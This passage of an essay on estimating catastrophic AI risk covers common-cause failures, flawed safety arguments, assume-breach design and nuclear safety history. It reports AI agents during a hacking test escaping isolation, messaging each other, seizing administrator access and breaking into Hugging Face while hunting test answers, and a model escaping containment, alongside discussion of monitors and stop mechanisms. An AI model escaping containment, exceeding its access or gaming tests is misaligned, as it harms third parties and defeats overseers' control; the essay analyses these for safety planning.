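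The analysis can't be used to estimate *c* because it contains judgements about which conditions might defeat a method, but no measured failure rates. Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which they consider promising because these work differently from training. Still, the analysis is good evidence against setting *c* to zero, as a developer does when it multiplies the failure rates of its training methods.

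Speed can also be a common cause of failure. Sakharov stresses that a safeguard is only useful if it acts before the harm becomes irreversible. Some LHC beam faults develop within one or a few turns of the ring, and no system could detect and respond to the fastest ones in time. Engineers therefore protect the machine with blocks of material that absorb the beam without detecting the fault first. If an AI incident became irreversible within ten minutes, and three safeguards each relied on a person who took half an hour to respond, all three would fail because they were too slow.

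A developer can have a complete list of scenarios and still underestimate the unrecoverable risk. If the 4% of recoverable events met three independent layers, the covered risk would be 0.004%. With the 2% common cause, it is about 0.084%. The extra risk comes from events that the developer listed as recoverable but that are unrecoverable when the common cause is present.

### When the argument itself is wrong

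A risk estimate also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is:

*P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)*

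This is the law of total probability again, with the possible futures split into those where the analysts were right and those where they were wrong. P(X|A) means "the probability of X given A".

A safety case might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, while a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that its argument is flawed and that the risk would be 4% if it were. The reviewer's overall estimate is then 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 4%, or about 0.3%. About two thirds of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

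The correction is larger for lower estimates. Ord and colleagues start with the report's estimate of one in a billion, allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure an argument is sound, so the chance of a mistake affects the risk far more than the estimate itself does.

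Ord and colleagues argue that if a risk estimate is extremely low, a flaw in the argument behind it is likely to mean the risk is higher than reported, because practically any other value is higher. For ordinary risks, they accept that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower. The estimate in the safety case above isn't so extreme, but a flaw could still raise the total much more than lower it. The total would fall only from 0.1% to 0.095% if the risk were zero whenever the argument was flawed, but it would rise to about 5.1% if catastrophe were certain in that case.

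To indicate how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They treat this as a minimum, because a paper can be wrong without being retracted. An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. One of their examples of a bad model is the one used for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers expected a yield of at most 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

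The LHC also had an unexpected accident in September 2008, just before Ord and colleagues published their paper, when an electrical fault damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov reports that the helium flow was substantially greater than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis, so that analysis had not covered the worst accident that could happen.

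A machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. Before the American accelerator RHIC started up, physicists estimated that the chance of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. After RHIC had been running for five years, two other researchers found an actual flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. After they corrected for this, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion. A risk estimate needs both the chance of a flaw and the danger if there is one, and showing that a safety case might be wrong addresses only the first.

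A second argument can help a lot if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Suppose the developer finds another argument for the 0.1% figure, also with a 5% chance of being flawed, and either argument is enough if it is sound. If the flaws are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both arguments are flawed, and the total risk estimate falls from about 0.3% to 0.11%. But arguments can have common causes of failure, just as safeguards can. If there is a 2% chance that a single mistake ruins both, the total is about 0.19%.

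An analyst can count the same danger twice, because a missing scenario is one way a safety argument can be flawed. If the analyst has already added 0.5% for an unrecoverable event, the 4% for a flawed argument shouldn't include that event.

### Replacing a guess with zero

One objection is that the new inputs are guesses. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to calculate the 0.5% from, or a large sample of AI safety cases to show whether 5% are flawed. Adding a guess to a carefully measured 0.2% may make the total look better founded than it is. Anyone can also invent a scenario, give it a probability of 1% and demand that a developer take it seriously.

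The objection is right that these numbers need support, which the arithmetic doesn't provide. But leaving the scenario out gives the same total as setting its risk to zero, and zero is usually harder to defend than a small positive number. A developer can honestly avoid this by presenting the 0.2% as the risk from the listed scenarios alone, with no claim about the total. If a board then compared the 0.2% with its limit for total risk, however, the board would be setting the risk from all other scenarios to zero.

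*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. They have no alternative when they can't avoid a choice because doing nothing is also an option with risks to weigh.

Even a very rough estimate of the omitted risk can be useful. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique of the frameworks that companies had in early 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that an order-of-magnitude estimate is far more informative than none, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from 2% or 0.2%. If the covered risk is 0.2% and the limit is 1%, a developer could go ahead if the omitted risk were 0.2%, but not if it were 2%.

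Collman and colleagues also show that a developer can underestimate risk by leaving out many small scenarios. Anthropic's policy at the time asked for a compelling case that no single unevaluated threat model posed substantial risk. They object that this doesn't limit the combined risk. Twenty omitted scenarios with a 0.05% chance each add up to about 1%, five times the covered risk in the example. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence at the current level of understanding, but their point about combined risk doesn't depend on that view.

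People can also work backwards from the decision without guessing a precise probability, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and that a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. They granted that the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed. The LHC would then be worth running only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15%. They did not claim to know that chance, but they objected that nobody had given a substantive argument for putting it so low.

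The same method works for the AI example. If the limit is 0.3% and the covered risk is 0.2%, the omitted risk must be below 0.1%. The developer doesn't need a more precise estimate than that, but it does need an argument that the omitted risk is under 0.1%, which outsiders can challenge. If well-informed people disagree about whether it is, the board can't use the risk estimate to decide whether to release the model, however precisely the developer has measured the covered risk.

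## When is it reasonable to set unrecoverable scenarios aside?

A developer can often reasonably have no plan for surviving an unrecoverable scenario, but leaving the scenario out of the risk estimate is much harder to justify. The usual arguments for setting such scenarios aside are about how a developer should spend its effort. A developer also has to decide whether to build the model at all, and for that it needs to know the danger from every scenario, including those it can't do anything about later.

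### Playing to your outs

In card games such as Magic, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a forum post about existential risk from AI, argues that if people are losing badly, they should act like a good Magic player and choose strategies that have a chance of winning.

Suppose a card player will lose next turn unless they draw one of 4 useful cards from the 40 left in the deck. They should prepare for those 4, because any of the other 36 loses the game regardless of preparation. But counting all 40 cards, their chance of winning is still only 10%, so they should refuse an even bet that they will win.

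When choosing between two safeguards, a developer can ignore the cases in which neither would help, but those cases count when deciding whether to release the model, because they are part of the risk of releasing it.

The post suggests that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, for example by searching for new ways to align AI. It doesn't tell readers to assume that some unlikely, clever scheme will work. Looking for outs is good advice because nobody knows which defences against AI are possible, whereas a Magic player knows what is in the deck. A scenario may look hopeless only because few people have looked for a defence.

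Whether to look for a way to prevent an unrecoverable event depends partly on how likely the event is. The developer in the earlier example faces a 0.5% yearly chance of one. Suppose a research project has a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to prevent four fifths of such events. On average, it would cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points, a quarter of what the developer would gain by raising its ordinary safeguards from 95% to 99% effectiveness. If the two cost the same, the ordinary safeguards should come first. But if the yearly chance of the event were 5%, the same research would cut the risk by 0.4 points and should come first. The developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of a scenario's likelihood before it can sensibly leave the scenario out of its plan.

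### When trial and error fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this method works for AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), humanity probably survives, because people can see the problems and fix them. If AI does kill everyone, he argues, it will generally be because the method failed, so people who want to reduce the risk should generally focus on the cases where it fails.

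Suppose, for illustration, that trial and error has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of failing, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% if it works and 30% if it fails. The total risk is 3.9%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the less likely case, where trial and error fails. A developer that prepared only for problems it could fix as it went along would leave most of the risk unaddressed.

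The result depends on the numbers, though. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous behaviour to become visible early, so they might put the chance that trial and error fails much lower. If that chance were 1% and everything else stayed the same, less than a quarter of the risk would come from the case where trial and error fails.

Even if most of the danger is in the hard cases, effort might do more good elsewhere. Most technical fields progress by trial and error, so research that has to do without it may achieve less. In the original example, halving the risk in the easier case would save 0.45 percentage points. Work on the harder case would have to remove more than 15% of its risk to do better. That doesn't seem an impossible target, but nobody knows whether current research can meet it. (Some research may also turn a hard case into an easier one, for example by letting developers practise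 on a weak model before they face the same problem in a strong one.)

Wentworth's argument is compatible with the advice to play to your outs, because people may be able to prevent a disaster even if they couldn't learn from it afterwards. That advice is a reason to neglect only the cases in which nothing anyone does at any stage would help, and these are a much smaller group than the unrecoverable scenarios.

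### Mossad or not-Mossad

Computer security has its own version of the case for exclusion. In *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) jokes that if security people are right, the only provably safe thing to do is stare at a horseshoe. In a passage reprinted in *Mickens on Security* (2015), Mickens compares the threat models in security papers to the script of a deranged telenovela and offers a simpler one, in which your adversary is either Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or not-Mossad. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably protect you from not-Mossad, but nothing will protect you from Mossad.

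It can be reasonable to set unrecoverable scenarios aside because engineers use threat models to choose between designs, and an attacker who defeats every design gives them no reason to prefer one over another. For example, including a superintelligence that can get past anything in a threat model doesn't help an engineer choose a monitoring system.

But many attackers are more capable than a common criminal and less capable than Mossad, and defenders can save themselves a lot of work by calling them unbeatable. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded ordinary employees with access to model weights, as well as states that targeted the company. An engineer acting alone is much less capable than Mossad, and there are known ways to limit what one employee can do.

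Even an unbeatable attacker can matter to a decision. A newspaper may be unable to keep an intelligence service out of its computers, but it can choose not to store the names of its sources on them. An AI developer has even more choice, because a model able to defeat all its safeguards would be an adversary it had created, whereas the readers of Mickens's essay did not create Mossad.

### Drawing the boundary

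Before engineers can argue that a system is safe, they have to decide what counts as part of it. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that they usually draw the boundary around the parts the system's designer controls and treat everything else as its environment. If the boundary is too small, the safety argument misses some risks the designer is responsible for. If it is too big, engineers face "impossible situations" where they must deal with risks they can't control. They usually also limit the argument to the conditions they designed the system for, and to its intended use rather than attacks on it.

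This is a good reason to limit a plan. A carmaker controls a car's brakes but not the ice on the road, and it could never finish a safety case if it had to make every road safe. But ice still endangers the driver, so any estimate of the chance of a crash has to include it.

An AI developer can likewise say that it has no means of removing an escaped model from other people's computers. But it controls whether to train the model and what the model can reach before it escapes. Its safety case should therefore cover the chance of an escape, even if it leaves out the clean-up.

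Developers also need to check any limits that a safety argument places on operating conditions. An argument that held only offline could have been sound and still not have applied to the Claude break-ins, which happened online. A developer that relies on such a condition should estimate how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did.

Long mainly argues that engineers who apply these methods to highly capable AI immediately run into the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, a field of theory that studies how agents pursue goals and make decisions. If Long is right, developers may not yet know where the boundary of such a system should be. Long doesn't offer the boundary as an excuse for leaving out the worst scenarios.

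### Crowding out the known dangers

Studying speculative scenarios, such as a takeover by superintelligence, can also take a safety team's time away from fixing weaknesses that AI agents have already exploited. This is a practical concern because mundane failures, such as a misconfigured test, played a large part in the break-ins of 2026.

In these cases, though, the two kinds of work overlap, since better isolation and monitoring would help against both a clumsy agent today and the early stages of an unrecoverable escape later. They compete more directly when the speculative work has no other use, as with planning how people might use a second AI to fight a rogue one. That is a reason to limit such work, but less of a reason to avoid estimating the risk, since a rough estimate takes far less time than a defence.

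If a guess about the risk from the omitted scenarios dominates the total risk estimate, better safeguards will barely change the total, and a board may conclude that the safeguards aren't worth paying for. The developer can avoid this by showing the board the measured risk and the guess separately.

### Who gains from a lower figure?

A low risk estimate makes it easier for an AI company to release a model, attract investors and argue against strict rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written as Anthropic prepared to go public, Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself and argues that any emerging technology "bends toward money". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

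A company can have a good reason to leave out a scenario even if it profits from doing so, so the incentive doesn't prove a motive. A company may also benefit from emphasizing frightening scenarios. When Amodei proposed tougher rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was using such scenarios as marketing or seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine.

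These suspicions can all be true at once. A company might gain by emphasizing the danger of AI in general, which makes its products sound powerful, while playing down the danger of the model it is about to sell. Claims that play down that model's danger deserve more scrutiny because they affect whether it goes on sale.

Outsiders can test for bias without guessing at motives by checking whether a company treats speculative dangers and speculative defences alike. A company that leaves out a scenario because nobody can model it shouldn't take credit for a safeguard nobody has built. Anthropic comes close to taking such credit when it promises to develop a defence against backdoors if required.

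### Deciding not to build

Unlike the card player, who is already in the game, a developer with no safeguard against a scenario can still avoid it by not building the model, or by not using it in the way that creates the danger. Anthropic considered this possibility in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. In the essay's most pessimistic scenario, AI safety is essentially unsolvable, so people must not develop or deploy very advanced systems. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and to raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI.

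Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still accepts the principle. He believes it is possible to build AI safely but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The remark doesn't specify what evidence would change this belief. Without such a standard, outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to stopping, and the company could keep finding reasons to continue.

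Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI responsibly and drawing its competitors towards better practices. This doesn't show that the belief is wrong, and Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But Anthropic's strategy depends on the belief, so the company is badly placed to be the only judge of it.

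*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then fail.

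The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. It also doesn't establish that the problem has no solution. But it makes such scenarios harder for either company to dismiss as too speculative to estimate, because people close to the work take them seriously enough to argue for stopping.

Another option under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This avoids dangers from customers, such as someone using a model to make a weapon, but does much less about the risk that a model escapes or sabotages research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

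### Delay, and the power to block

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and prefers to slow it down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models.

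A delay is valuable if people can use the time to find a safeguard. If none exists, a six-week delay only postpones the catastrophe by six weeks, unless the developer is willing to keep waiting. Lotz reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed, so the catastrophe could in principle be avoided.

Avoiding or delaying AI can also do permanent harm. In the September essay, Amodei recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose delaying AI by a year would postpone cures and lead to a million deaths. A million is 0.0125% of eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. That threshold is low, perhaps too low, because almost anyone could invent a scenario that exceeds it. An argument for avoiding AI therefore needs a well-supported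 estimate as much as an argument for building it does.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else builds the same model in the meantime. Amodei argues that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. A company can avoid creating a danger itself, but only governments can stop all the developers in a country. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. By late November, the proposal had grown to include a government power to block training as well as releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

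The extension to training matters a great deal for unrecoverable scenarios because a power to block a model's release would come too late if the model could escape or sabotage research while still inside the company. A proposal from OpenAI's leaders would go further by having companies prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. Under a rule like that, the lack of a safeguard would stop a project by default, without the government first having to show that the project was dangerous.

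None of this is law. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, although the leaders of several competitors had also called for limits.

An American law would not bind developers in other countries either. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, it said all the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

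A government that could block training would still have to decide when to do so. If companies gave the government risk estimates that omitted every scenario without a safeguard, it would have no estimate for the cases in which blocking training was the only measure left.

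## What does assuming a breach add, and where does it stop?

A developer that builds a model despite gaps in its defences can still plan for a defence to fail. Computer security engineers call this "assume breach" and design a system as if an attacker were already inside it. In AI, the practice leads developers to plan for failures they might otherwise leave out, such as a model escaping its test environment. It helps much less with unrecoverable scenarios, because a plan for responding to a breach is useful only if people can still carry it out.

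### Trusting nothing inside the network

Companies used to protect their networks with strong outer defenses and few checks inside, so an attacker who got in could go almost anywhere. Zero trust is a set of design principles meant to fix this. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the trusted part of a network to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security mingles freely. The guide recommends making each trusted area as small as possible, which in an airport would mean checking passengers again at every shop and gate.

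Under zero trust, nobody gets access to anything just by being on the company's network. The system checks who is asking, and from what device, before it opens each resource, and it grants only the access the task needs. It keeps monitoring afterwards and can withdraw access if something looks wrong. Rose and colleagues say less about recovery, but they note that zero trust needs wider "resiliency practices" to be effective. Examples include backups and a rehearsed plan for restoring systems.

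The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* assume that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred. Engineers can build systems on this assumption with existing products. NIST worked with 24 collaborators to assemble 19 examples.

### One stolen account

Suppose an attacker tricks a company employee into revealing a password. If the company also requires a code from the employee's phone, the attack may end there. But the code may not stop an attacker who has also stolen the employee's phone and laptop.

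On an older network, the attacker could now look for a way into the payroll system or the company's source code. A zero trust system refuses those requests because this employee has no reason to make them. It still lets the attacker into the personnel database, because the real employee uses it every day.

The attacker starts copying 100 personnel files a minute. The employee normally opens about 20 a day, so the monitoring system flags the account and cuts off its access after ten minutes. Security staff cancel the password, restore any altered records from a backup and warn the people whose files the attacker copied.

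The company has lost only 1,000 files, which is a good result, but it can't get them back. That result also took some luck, since the attacker never reached the system that decides who gets access, and the alarm went off after ten minutes instead of ten weeks.

### Weights, misuse and the model itself

An AI developer can apply the same reasoning to theft of its model weights. Before a theft, it can assume that an intruder or a dishonest employee is already inside the company, and limit which people and programs can reach the weights. (Anthropic's 2025 security standard left many such employees out of its scope.) After a theft, the developer can't cancel the stolen copy as it would a password, so it has to plan for what the thief might do. It could warn governments and, if the model is good at hacking, use its own copy to find and fix the weaknesses that the thief's copy would look for.

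Developers also plan for users who get a model to answer dangerous requests it was trained to refuse. According to SC Media, OpenAI may block an unsafe answer, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement, which can end in a ban. These measures work well against a fraudster who needs the model's help with thousands of messages, because closing the account stops most of the harm. They are much weaker when one answer is enough to do the damage, because a banned user still has the information.

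In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that a breach could come from the model itself, even if the model isn't malicious. He wants companies to treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or be compromised by an attacker (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Engineers can't yet trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights the way they can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code.

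Nadella therefore wants the controls outside the model. The company would decide what the model can access and keep tamper-proof records of what it does. No model would check its own work, and no important outcome would depend on one model alone. An authorised person could always stop a model in the middle of a task. Nadella also calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but doesn't think it is enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful.

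Comparing AI models to insiders is helpful because companies have long experience with employees who have a lot of access and might misuse it. But the comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. A dishonest employee usually acts alone, works at human speed and has reason to fear prison. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and because they all have the same flaws, they could all become untrustworthy together.

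Assuming that a model may misbehave works well when people notice early and the damage is small. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to a much more serious failure.

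### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

That failure was the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, on computers meant to isolate them from the internet. Some tasks may have had no solution, and the agents looked for answers elsewhere. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

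| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages without permission and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to a shared software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed; regained internet access once it was back | Security staff closed one known route, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
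| 9–13 July | Broke into an application on the cloud platform Modal, then into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July; an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and went public |

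The isolation failed first, partly because a service that many agents shared gave them a way to reach each other and the internet. OpenAI might still have contained the problem, since its staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' improvised message board or see why it mattered. They fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests. If they had assumed a breach, they would have presumed that the agents had other ways out and kept the tests off until they had looked for them. (This is easier to see in hindsight.)

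OpenAI's decisive alert came about eight weeks after the first signs and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Hugging Face, although it didn't know whose agents were responsible, had therefore noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

Much of the damage was repairable. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and tightened its security. It reports no effect on its customers' data. But the agents had obtained some private data from Hugging Face and copied part of it to a public page, and deleting that page wouldn't delete any copies other people had made.

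Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI during its response. Fortune (2026) reports that it first tried a model from a leading US developer, but the model's restrictions on hacking hindered the defence, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. A safeguard against misuse had made recovery harder, a problem that a developer could have discovered in advance by rehearsing a response.

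The agents' aims limited the harm at least as much as the defences did. They were looking for test answers. Most already had the correct ones but wrongly believed they needed more to pass, and the hacking did not improve their scores. Agents with the same access and a more dangerous aim could have done more harm in the same nine or ten days.

### How fast can a company stop a model?

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the model by hand.

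*Control Room* describes OpenAI's new, faster way to stop its models, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so a technical failure should no longer leave a model running. With the September timings, this would have cut nearly three hours to less than 20 minutes.

Noticing the problem and deciding what to do would take almost all of the remaining time. A 35-second stop would not have helped on 27 June, because staff saw an alert and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI now relies less on staff judgement for the most serious breaches. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, its work pauses automatically.

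The rapid stop is one of several layers that OpenAI set out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises them. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to get past the barriers. Before employees use a model more widely, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Further tests, some by outsiders, come before public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

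OpenAI sensibly doesn't claim that its isolated environments are unbreakable. California has sued the company over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from test environments. If that number is roughly right, escapes are routine and OpenAI should plan for them.

### What has to survive the breach

Someone who assumes a breach still has to trust something. Rose and colleagues call the software that grants access the system's key component. They warn that an administrator could change its rules, and that a compromised version could let an attacker in. In July, OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and took control of a research cluster, but the company still had other systems and staff it could rely on.

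OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Human defenders may be too slow without such help. But if the defending models are copies or close relatives of the model they monitor, they may share its hidden flaws. Undetected misalignment could then make several layers of defense fail together, a common-cause failure that leaves the company without a defender it can trust. Agents that had spread to computers around the world would create a similar problem, because responders might not know which computers were still safe to use.

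Zero trust does not stop a gradual loss of control, because there is no intruder and the people giving up control are the trusted part of the system. If a bank's managers decide that an AI system should approve loans, the access software will correctly let it do so. The software can check whether the managers have authorised a request, but not whether their decision was wise.

Detection also has to come before the harm is irreversible. It came too late to keep the agents out of Hugging Face, even though they did little to hide. A misaligned model that concealed its aims might trigger no alert. Verma argues that companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the break-ins of 2026, but that nobody can contain a threat they haven't detected. For an engineered pathogen, the first clear sign could be an outbreak.

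In some scenarios even immediate detection isn't enough, because nobody can call back stolen weights or a released pathogen. The developer then needs limits that work before the irreversible step, such as requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights. By assuming a breach, the developer can prevent an unrecoverable scenario if these limits hold, but it has no way to recover once the irreversible step has happened.

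### A design without a risk figure

An engineer who assumes a breach treats its probability as 1 in order to design for it. This is a useful fiction, but a risk estimate needs the real probability:

*P(catastrophe through a breach) = P(breach) × P(containment fails, given a breach)*

Here, "breach" means only a breach that would end in catastrophe if nobody contained it. Suppose two developers use the same design, which contains 95% of breaches. One has a 1% yearly chance of a breach and the other a 40% chance. Their yearly risks of catastrophe are 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold difference that nobody could see from the design.

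The 95% figure also needs a basis. Containment works only if a trustworthy part of the system survives, someone notices the breach in time, and the damage so far is reversible. If the chances of these are 98%, 90% and 95%, each conditional on the ones before it, containment works about 84% of the time. Assuming a breach gives a developer a reason to estimate these three probabilities but doesn't supply the estimates, which may be little better than guesses for a model more capable than any so far.

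NIST treats adopting zero trust and assessing risk as separate tasks. Rose and colleagues write that a properly built zero trust system can reduce overall risk, but they don't say by how much, and US agencies that adopt one must still identify and evaluate their risks separately, then accept or mitigate each one. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks from its most dangerous models, but nobody can derive a number for "sufficiently" from a list of layers.

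A cautious developer could leave the probability of a breach at 1 and report the result as an upper limit. With the 84% above, the limit would be 16%, which is too high to be reassuring but errs on the safe side. The limit would cover only harm that begins with a breach. A gradual loss of control might involve no breach, so the developer would have to add that risk separately.

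## How does nuclear safety treat accidents it cannot contain?

American nuclear regulators once left accidents they could not contain out of their environmental reviews because they judged them too improbable to discuss. International guidance now asks designers of new plants to limit the damage from most such accidents and to show that the rest are physically impossible or extremely unlikely. Much of this change came only after accidents proved the earlier judgements wrong.

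### The accidents a plant must withstand

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps giving off heat. If the cooling fails, the core can melt. If the containment building around the reactor also fails, radioactive material escapes. Engineers can't design for every way this might happen, so they choose a set of accidents, called the design basis, that the plant must withstand. For example, they calculate what a break in a large cooling pipe would do and give the plant emergency pumps that can handle it with some margin.

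Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* explains that probability is only implicit in the choice of design-basis accidents, with no figure attached. Anything worse is a beyond-design-basis event, which the NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* defines as one that is possible but designers did not fully consider because they thought it too unlikely. It may involve more simultaneous failures than they assumed, or a larger flood or earthquake.

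The choice of which events to design for can be arbitrary. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’* gives an example from New Orleans, where the planner of the flood defences excluded some historic hurricanes from the calculations as outliers.

Core meltdowns became beyond-design-basis accidents partly because engineers lost confidence that they could contain one. Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that until 1966 experts counted on the containment building to hold the radioactivity whatever else went wrong. Then reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment.

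Some advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, wanted stronger containments. A task force instead endorsed the industry's solution of making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC also moved research money from studying how molten cores behave to testing emergency cooling. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that "we had to argue" that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to make reactors unsafe.

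Critics may suspect that people called a scenario unlikely because they had no answer to it, but they rarely get testimony this direct. The testimony doesn't show that the argument was false, since a meltdown could have been both uncontainable and very improbable. But the AEC now needed good evidence about the probability of a meltdown, and it didn't have any.

### Too improbable to discuss

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) estimates of the probability of a major reactor accident varied widely. In 1957, a study for the AEC found that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, and it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. For an update in 1965, one contractor estimated a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, while a second method gave a probability between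 one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Wellock reports that the AEC's staff considered these estimates useless.

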